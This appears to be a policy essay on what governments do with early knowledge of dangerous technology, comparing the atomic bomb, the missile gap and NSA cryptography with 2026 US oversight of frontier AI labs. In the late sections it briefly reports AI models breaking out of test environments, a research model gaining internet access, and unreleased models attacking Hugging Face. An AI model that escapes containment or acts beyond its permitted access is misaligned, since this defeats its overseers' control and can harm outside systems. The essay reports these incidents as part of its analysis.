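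Still, a government that could give such orders would benefit from accurate information about both sides. In the 2013 model, a leader can raise its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If officials knew that their best lab was 0.3 ahead of a foreign rival and that enmity was 0.5, they could order the lab to raise its safety to 0.6. If they overestimated the lead and ordered more safety than the actual lead allowed, the rival could cut its own precautions and win with a more dangerous system.

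## What history and war games show about states that learned early

Real governments have often ignored an early warning or acted on it years later for a different reason, whereas officials in formal models understand what they learn and act on it at once. The atomic bomb, the supposed "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 and the growth of civilian cryptography show what states did with early knowledge of a dangerous technology. War games are weaker evidence, but they can put officials in situations that haven't happened yet.

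### Four governments hear about the bomb

In December 1938, physicists found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realized that if each split released enough new neutrons, it would start a chain reaction that might power a bomb. In early 1939, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard and his friends asked colleagues in America, Britain, France and Denmark to withhold their results. A French team led by Frédéric Joliot declined, partly because it expected others to publish first. In April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them alerted the British and German governments, which began to support research.

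Szilard then tried the American government. He drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, and the economist Alexander Sachs took it to President Roosevelt on October 11, 1939. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, that he believed Germany was supporting the research, and that the United States should do the same. The immediate result was a committee that rarely met, rather than an arms race. When Szilard asked it in April 1940 to help keep sensitive results secret, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

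| Government | Early warning | First response | What made it commit to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Letters from its own physicists, April 1939 | A modest research program | It never committed |
| Britain | A physicist's warning, spring 1939 | Experiments, then an expert committee in 1940 | The committee's report of July 1941 |
| United States | Einstein's letter, October 1939 | A committee that did little | The same British report |
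| Soviet Union | A physicist's plea in February 1941 and a spy's report that October | None until September 1942, then a small project | Hiroshima |

The British report gave officials figures they could plan around, estimating that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two to three years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, contrasts this with a 1942 German meeting. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed for a bomb. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists weren't serious.

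A Soviet spy sent the British report to Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Within the Soviet Union, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had also urged a military program, but leading Moscow scientists opposed it. Stalin approved a small project only in September 1942, after he had also learned of German work.

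Högselius and Klüppelberg give the spies more credit in *Bomb geographies*, because the spies' reports led the Kremlin to take its nuclear physicists seriously. But the Soviet bomb project stayed small. In May 1945, its leaders asked for only 400 more people for their main laboratory, even though Soviet agents had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the state's highest priority. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium.

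Soviet leaders therefore knew a great deal about the American project for almost four years without racing to match it. They began to race when the bomb had worked and its effects were public. This counts against the idea that secret knowledge of a breakthrough is enough to start a race, though the war makes the case hard to interpret. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little to spare for a weapon that might take years to build. A government at peace could have done much more with the same intelligence.

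### Fear of a rival that was far behind

American scientists began to fear in 1942 that Germany would get the bomb first. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes how General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, took control of all atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943. A little over a year later, his team found strong evidence that the Germans were far behind, which convinced American leaders. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994), British scientists had known this since the summer of 1943, but they made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they did say.

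The news about Germany did not slow the work. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because Germany no longer posed a threat. The United States was still at war with Japan, and FAS writes that Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, wanted to use the weapon. A government that starts a project because of a rival can easily find other reasons to finish it.

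Germany may have made a similar mistake about America. Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Heisenberg later attributed the Nazi government's new interest in nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb. At the time, the American government had barely started work on one.

After the war, the United States let its atomic intelligence service decay. American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet test of August 1949 shocked them. According to the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), American strategy had assumed the country's nuclear monopoly would last about a decade, so the test contributed to a major review of policy toward the Soviet Union.

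The surprise also affected the decision to build a hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer opposed it. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), explains that the bomb's supporters prevailed by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, although the United States knew nothing about Soviet work on such a bomb. Soviet physicists were spending years on an unworkable early American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed to them, and they found their own version of the successful American design only in 1954. President Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead, and the American tests that followed, made the Soviet effort more urgent.

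Better information about the Soviet Union might have weakened the argument for hurrying in 1950, but learning more about American laboratories could not have, because the government owned them and already knew what they had. Officials would likewise learn nothing about China from frontier labs' reports.

### What silence revealed

American physicists eventually censored themselves. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before publication. A committee of physicists decided which ones to withhold, without government involvement.

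This secrecy probably slowed Germany. Enrico Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and sustain a chain reaction. Fermi kept the measurement secret at a senior colleague's request. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and abandoned carbon for heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

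The same secrecy alerted Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit. While serving in the air force in 1942, he looked through foreign journals and noticed that articles on splitting the atom had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a secret weapon and wrote to Stalin that April, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. American physicists had also failed to respond to Flerov's discovery. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was developing the bomb.

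Whether the silence changed what the Soviet government did is less clear. Moscow had already had the British report for six months when Flerov wrote, and Holloway traces the order of September 1942 to information about German work. According to Scientific Russia's short profile of Flerov, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. His letter shows that an expert can infer a secret program from missing papers, but not that a government will act on the inference before spies confirm it.

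Some scientists wanted to tell Stalin openly about the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr hoped that the Americans and Soviets would see it as a common threat, and a US government committee recommended telling Stalin about it before its use on Japan. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman mentioned to Stalin only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway once agreed with Bohr but now thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and might have taken a fuller statement as a threat. He still believes that candor could have reduced the bomb's damage to relations between the two countries, which held no substantive talks about it between Hiroshima and June 1946.

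### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a similar rocket. A US intelligence estimate that December suggested the Soviets could have about 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so little evidence of one. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he would not reveal the secret flights to answer his critics.

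Satellites settled the question. The first film recovered from space, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for these missiles at 10 to 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had dozens.

The American missile buildup did not slow after the new estimate. Kennedy, by then president, had sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programs in March 1961, and both kept growing. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines to carry 656 Polaris missiles. The Air Force had asked for far more Minuteman missiles, so the better intelligence may have helped limit the number. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in a September 1967 speech that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known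 more about Soviet plans.

The satellites had counted launchers, but McNamara was talking about plans. A missile force takes years to build, so officials who knew that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 still prepared for the number they might have in 1966. Early reports from AI labs have the same limitation. They describe what a lab has now, but a government worried about a race will plan for what its rival could have in two years.

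The Soviet reaction was worse than American officials had hoped. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States was well ahead, which exposed Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missiles he didn't have. Historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then built missiles rapidly, and by about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

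Later, the satellites also made arms limits possible. The 1972 arms agreement capped the number of missile launchers, and each country could check the other's from orbit without sending inspectors.

### The NSA and civilian cryptography

Cryptography is the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because companies and universities made the advances and the NSA was the agency interested in them. In the mid-1970s, IBM designed a cipher that the US government planned to adopt as a public standard, the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA examined it before adoption and persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a key short enough to find by trying every possibility, and wondered whether it had hidden a weakness in the cipher's central tables.

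In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attacking ciphers, which the tables resisted unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had known about the method since 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The agency's early access had helped protect the cipher against one attack while leaving it open to another, and for more than 15 years the public could not tell which suspicions were justified.

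The NSA had less success with universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a method that lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and researchers at MIT soon produced a practical system. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering association that publishing such work could break arms export law, but the researchers kept publishing. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. After public protests, it lifted both orders within months.

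The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida dissented, but other researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The field kept growing, with an annual conference from 1981 and companies selling its inventions. A 1987 secrecy order on work by Israeli researchers was rescinded within weeks because they had already presented it abroad.

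Voluntary review did not lead to control over research, though opponents of early visibility might have predicted that it would. But the government kept export rules that held back strong encryption in many American products until officials relaxed them in 2000. The Commerce Department used the same kind of power against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

States also did not always use what they learned early. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered the essentials of the Stanford and MIT methods by 1974. The agency kept them secret until 1997 and apparently found little use for them, while companies built an industry on the public versions.

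### What players do in war games

There is no historical case of a private company telling its government that its product has begun to improve itself, but war games let people act one out. In Intelligence Rising, which academics began developing in 2019, participants play government leaders and company executives as AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the results support fears of reckless competition.

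Three of the game's facilitators reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 and found that companies tended to form blocs with their own governments, so an American side faced a Chinese one. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to what companies had already done. Rival players cooperated mostly after an intervention from above, and seldom by reaching an agreement on their own.

These findings support both sides of the argument about early visibility. Earlier notice might help slow governments do better, and companies seem to need somebody above them to make them cooperate. But a government leading a national bloc might use the notice to help its own companies win.

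The method can't settle which is more likely. The facilitators relied on their memories of games they had run themselves, so striking games may have counted for more than ordinary ones. Players also know the game is about an AI race, and they lose nothing if it ends in catastrophe. The rules also determine some of the outcomes. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the moderator's judgment about China, and the article doesn't attribute it to a choice by the Chinese team.

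RAND has since run a larger series called Day After AGI. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 two-hour exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the most relevant scenario. In six runs, participants advised the president after hearing that China had started a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support.

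Participants first had to judge whether the claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess them quickly. Many then proposed ways to help American labs, such as investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

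Everyone in the room had the same news, so their disagreement came from what they already believed about AGI. This fits the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which the choice to race depends on how officials value winning alone. The scenario also encouraged a competitive answer, because it opened with a Chinese sprint and the company asked for help. The discussion might have been different if the company had reported losing control of its model.

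Other recent exercises start from a crisis, so they are more informative about late discovery than about early visibility. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI crisis. A better test of early visibility would run one of these crises twice and give officials several months' notice in only one version.

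### How far private labs resemble these cases

The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose was gone, even though it had no customers or shareholders. A frontier lab has investors to repay and competitors at home, so it would have even less reason to stop if it learned that China was far behind. The government would have to order a slowdown or pay for one.

Commercial labs also show what their technology can do by selling it. Stalin saw what an atomic bomb could do only when the United States used one, but anyone in Beijing can judge American AI from the models on sale. A secret report about a somewhat better model would therefore add less to a rival's knowledge than the British report did in 1941. A report that a lab had automated its research could still add a lot, because no product would reveal it.

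Flerov's method of looking for missing papers would work less well against AI companies. Physicists in 1940 normally published their results, so their silence suggested secret work. AI companies keep many results private for commercial reasons, so a rival that noticed missing papers couldn't tell a military secret from a trade secret. Missing products would be more revealing. If a lab that usually launched a model every few months stopped launching them but kept buying chips, a foreign analyst might well guess that it was using its best models internally.

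Labs may take false comfort from the failure of the 1978 secrecy orders. Cryptographers needed little more than paper and a modest computer, and they could publish abroad if Washington objected. A frontier lab needs enormous data centers, imported chips and a lot of electricity, and a government can obstruct access to all of them. The lab may also want the NSA as a customer, which gives the agency influence it never had over most professors. Such a company would find it harder to refuse voluntary review.

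## What the US government did once it saw frontier models in 2026

In 2026 American labs built models so good at hacking, and later at the mathematics behind encryption, that security agencies wanted to see them before the public did. The labs mostly let them. This was the first real test of what a government does with early visibility, though not a clean one, because officials were inspecting, using and restricting some of the same models at the same time.

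### A restricted model and an 18-day ban

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to find and repair flaws in their own software. Security agencies also got access. By June, according to reports the Cairo Review cites, the NSA was using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency's early access came in the form of a tool to use, so it did not inspect the model first and decide later whether to adopt it.

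The executive order of June 2 set up voluntary reviews of new models. On June 5 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The Congressional Research Service describes it as guidance for speeding up the development and use of AI for national security. Under the memorandum, agencies may adopt only systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must use them lawfully. It also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to help companies protect their data centers and models. This help could include joint testing and research.

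The memorandum ordered security agencies to use frontier models more widely three days after the NSA was given the job of deciding which ones were dangerous. It may well have been a response to Mythos, but it can't have been a response to anything the new reviews found, since the agencies had until August to set them up.

On June 9 Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. On June 12 an export-control directive took both offline. Export rules normally keep technology from foreigners, but this one also cut off Americans, presumably because a company selling an online service can't easily tell who is using it.

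Part of the government lost access too. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 23 that some NSA staff could no longer use the model. According to *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool NYT*, a California Telegraph reprint from the Russian outlet RT, the *New York Times* reported that the agency had been using the model to find software weaknesses and lost it after the export restrictions. It looks as if the officials who wanted to restrict the model had not consulted those who relied on it, since an administration with a single plan for taking over a useful weapon would hardly have taken it away from its own hackers.

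The directive ended on June 30, after 18 days. It says little about early notice, because both models had already launched when officials acted.

The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its next major model. A request like this needs no statute, and there is no order for a court to overturn. It is also much harder for outsiders to track than an export order, which has start and end dates.

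### Choosing the customers

Until July, the labs decided who could use their restricted models. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. On July 17 CNBC reported that the White House was now making those decisions. According to the summary of that report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both partner lists needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle.

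The White House replied that participation was voluntary and denied that it approved releases. The denial may be narrowly true, since approving a list of customers is different from approving a launch, but the difference hardly matters when only listed customers can use the model. The June order had provided for the government and the developer to choose these customers together. If CNBC's two sources were right, the government had taken over the decision within about six weeks.

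In early August the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, after several models had broken out of their test environments. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" and that the companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts. CBS News reported in September that officials had finished the framework for testing models later in August but had not published it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a launch was delayed because of a rule or an official's preference.

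On August 27, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Bennet (2026) reports in *Tim Kosiba* that the NSA was in talks with several developers, mainly those with the most advanced systems, to carry out the voluntary testing program. Kosiba did not name the developers or confirm that any had let the agency see an unreleased model.

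Much of Kosiba's talk was about buying AI, although the remark about access is easy to read as a demand to look inside the labs. Kosiba said AI was improving so fast that the NSA had to acquire and field it more aggressively. Access could mean using a service the company hosts, running a model on the government's own computers, or testing the security of classified networks. Only some of these would give the agency any information about unreleased models.

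### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had been quarreling with Anthropic for months when the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about this kind of penalty. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October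 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument could apply to any lab, because every developer can change how its models behave, and an agency that depends on a model has reason to worry about this. If the government responds by weakening the developer's influence, greater military use leads directly to greater state control, as opponents of early visibility predict.

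But the dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude. A government that had never seen an unreleased model could have made the same demand, so the dispute wasn't an effect of early visibility. Still, it shows how hard this administration will press a company that tries to limit military use, which a lab might consider before it invites the NSA to look at its next model.

Even while Anthropic was under the Pentagon's risk designation, the NSA was using the company's models to look for software flaws.

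### A pause in code-breaking research

The closest thing to a pure case of early visibility began with research that labs had not made public. Encryption protects bank accounts, messages and most other internet traffic by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical time. On July 28 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither endangered a system in use, and Anthropic published both.

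Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI, the civilian testing office, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these talks had been going on since the summer and that the administration asked the labs to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it.

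Anthropic has held off on AI-powered cryptography research since October, and Google nearly stopped its own in November, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report's two anonymous sources say that OpenAI paused too. VandeHei is less sure that every lab complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts a *New York Times* report that the NSA had also asked the two companies to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

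On December 2 the NSA called on organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption faster, meaning newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology firms backed the call. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies said that the newer standards did not share these weaknesses and that they had consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

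This is close to what supporters of early notice hope for. The labs warned the government before anyone had used the discoveries in an attack, and the government then warned the people who needed to upgrade. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Communication with the public still went badly. On the day of the call to upgrade quickly, the NSA and two other offices issued a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

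Opponents can point to the rules the NSA then drafted and showed to the companies. The rules would require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and would limit how paying customers could use a model to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA is also considering a requirement that it see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government imposed the clearances, they would be its strictest limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

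### Effects on release

Of the interventions below, only two clearly began with officials looking at something a lab had not released.

| Intervention | When | What officials were dealing with | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive | June 12 to 30 | Two models already launched | Both models went offline |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Summer | A new OpenAI model | Narrower access, to an unknown extent |
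| Approval of partner lists | Reported July 17 | Models for selected customers only | Government choice of customers |
| Supply-chain designation | Upheld September 25 | The terms of military use | Pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits |
| Cryptography pause | From October | Unpublished research | A halt to one kind of research |
| Models "rejected or pulled back" | Reported December 6 | Unreleased models | Delay or cancellation |

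The last row could be the most important, but very little about it is public. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but names no models and gives no dates. If he is right, the White House's July denial is no longer accurate, and review is voluntary only in the sense that no law requires it.

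A rejected model might have come back two weeks later with better safeguards, or it might never have come back. The lab might also have held it back without being asked, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept launching strong models through the autumn, so the reviews did not stop releases in general.

The June directive may have affected competition between labs more than it affected safety. For 18 days Anthropic could not sell its best models, while its American rivals could sell theirs. A lab that expects such treatment has reason to cooperate with officials early, but also to launch before officials have time to object.

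### Effects on military use

Military and intelligence use of AI grew during 2026, but it is difficult to attribute that to early visibility. Anthropic had announced that Mythos was good at hacking, so officials did not need a confidential briefing to learn it. The June memorandum did not depend on early access either. By September the NSA's cybersecurity chief was promising that AI would greatly speed up work that had taken analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*), but agencies can do that kind of work with commercially available models.

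The evidence for the opponents' view is that the same agency, the NSA, ran the secret tests and wanted the models for its own operations. In August its deputy director discussed both with the same companies. When an NSA employee asks to see a new model, the lab has no good way of knowing whether the agency wants to evaluate it or use it. Seeing a model and using it are clearly different in principle, but nobody in the government seems to have been responsible for keeping the two separate in 2026.

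Code-breaking may turn out to be the most direct example. Part of the NSA's job is to break other countries' codes. If it learns of a new method first, it can warn the owners of vulnerable systems or use the method against foreign systems for a while, and it has an interest in both. It faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when it had IBM keep a method of attack secret for years. This time it warned the public within months, though the details of the labs' discoveries remain private.

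Stopping all code-breaking research slows a lab down. Under the proposed rules, the lab could resume that research with a few cleared employees who report to the NSA first, which would make it closer to an intelligence program. One of Reuters' sources sees a risk that the government will classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it.

### Effects on control of the companies

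The events of 2026 provide more evidence of state control than of any other effect. In June officials used a formal legal power, and by July they were approving customers without one. By the end of the year they had persuaded three competing companies to stop a line of research and were discussing who could work on it.

Anton Leicht argues that a harsh restriction gives way to a milder one that stays. The first part of this sequence fits his argument well. The directive ended on June 30, and less than three weeks later CNBC reported that the government was approving the partner lists. Cryptography fits less well, because officials began with a polite request and then considered something stricter.

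The government also gave intelligence officials a larger role. On October 4 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal policy on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the members, but also the head of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, whose office oversees the agency. If so, early visibility helped put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy generally.

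None of this amounts to nationalization. The government took no shares, and the companies kept their boards and most of their freedom to decide what to build. The September accord between the White House and six companies leaves the companies largely to police themselves. Anthropic was also able to sue the government and win, at least in California.

The companies did not always resist. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a December 6 podcast that the government was right to decide how labs handle code-breaking research and who sees the results. He called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. But governments also have a strong interest in hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, and an agency that has learned it can stop one kind of research by asking will probably ask labs to stop other kinds.

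### Effects on the pace of development

In the known cases, officials who saw something alarming asked the labs to slow down or stop. This is the opposite of the main fear about early visibility, which is that officials who see what a lab has will push it to go faster. None of the interventions gave a lab extra chips, electricity or money to finish sooner.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, and somewhat surprising from a government whose stated aim is to lead the world in AI. But the interventions were narrow. Taking a model offline doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one. The cryptography pause is the only known case of an agency holding back research itself, and it didn't restrict the labs' other work. This roughly fits Cheng and Katzke's prediction that Washington might restrict particular dangerous uses but would not on its own slow frontier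 AI as a whole.

Even a narrow pause shrinks a lead if rivals keep working. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography and Chinese labs kept working at full speed, a two-month pause would use up two-thirds of the lead. If the lead were eight months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the pause would use up a quarter of it. Neither estimate of the lead measures skill at code-breaking, so the actual loss could be much larger or close to nothing.

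Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American companies can't. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly said in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries (quoted in 杨, 2026, *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*). But a pause leaves less for a spy to steal and gives banks and software companies more time to change their encryption. A pause is worth more if defenders use the time well and if China really is behind.

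A complaint like Soghoian's could also be used to argue for moving faster. Officials who conclude that China will find the same weaknesses within months may tell a cleared team to find them first. Whether early visibility slows this particular race will depend on what the NSA does with the research once it controls it.

Measuring the effect properly would require a comparison with a United States in which the labs made the same discoveries but told nobody. The nearest substitute is to compare Anthropic's conduct before and after the request. It published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July, but held off on new work from October. However, the discoveries were more dangerous by then, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos without being told to, so it might have stopped without the request. It also continued to announce some results. On November 30 it said that unreleased models had found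 a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers judged impractical.

Secrecy also distorts the record. The benchmarks are classified and the testing framework is unpublished, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. Researchers who are annoyed that their work has stopped have a reason to talk to reporters, while people in a classified program that is advancing quickly with a lab's help have strong reasons not to, including the risk of prison. The public evidence will therefore tend to show the government slowing AI development, even if it is also speeding it up elsewhere.

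### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI, not the government, imposed the longest known interruptions to frontier training in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the second pause and the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

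These pauses affected development more directly than anything the agencies are known to have done. The June directive stopped Anthropic's customers from using two models, whereas OpenAI stopped its own staff from training its next models. The cryptography pause lasted longer but covered only one subject.

There is no public sign that an agency asked for either pause. OpenAI attributes the September pause to the research model's internet access. The company had also been under pressure since July, when its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. In late August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent that attack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

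Officials might have played a private part in the September pause. The cryptography talks stayed secret for months, and the pause overlapped with the White House meeting where company leaders signed the accord on self-policing. A company about to promise the president that it could control its models would have had a good reason to stop and fix a leak, whether or not anyone told it to. If that is why the company paused, the government influenced the pause without ordering it, and perhaps without knowing much about the model.

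OpenAI's example also suggests that a lab can put safety ahead of speed for a week or two even with competitors close behind. It does not show that a lab would stop for six months, or that it would stop at all if only its own staff could see the problem.

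## How China and US allies reacted

If early visibility speeds up a race between states, its effects should be visible abroad as well as in Washington. China might push its own labs harder, as the security dilemma argument predicts, become more careful with its own models, or ask for talks. In 2026 it did some of all three. America's allies faced a different problem because, for about a month, the US government wanted the first look at new models for itself.

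### Signs of racing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and shared it with about a dozen large organizations, none of them Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found that few Chinese observers doubted what Anthropic said about the model. The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China were among the most alarmed. Mythos had found serious flaws in open-source software that Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals also use. Members of Project Glasswing could learn of these flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own and would stay exposed longer.

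The Chinese cybersecurity company 360 responded with its own tools. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who thought 360 was presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos. In June, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, showed one tool for finding software flaws and another for defense. According to Quartz (2026), Zhou said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". The company said the first tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind American ones but, according to The Decoder, said China could not wait for them to catch up.

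360 is the clearest case of a Chinese actor responding to Mythos by competing harder, but it has products to sell. Benincasa's comments appeared only 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, so 360 had probably already been working on such tools and found Mythos useful for advertising them.

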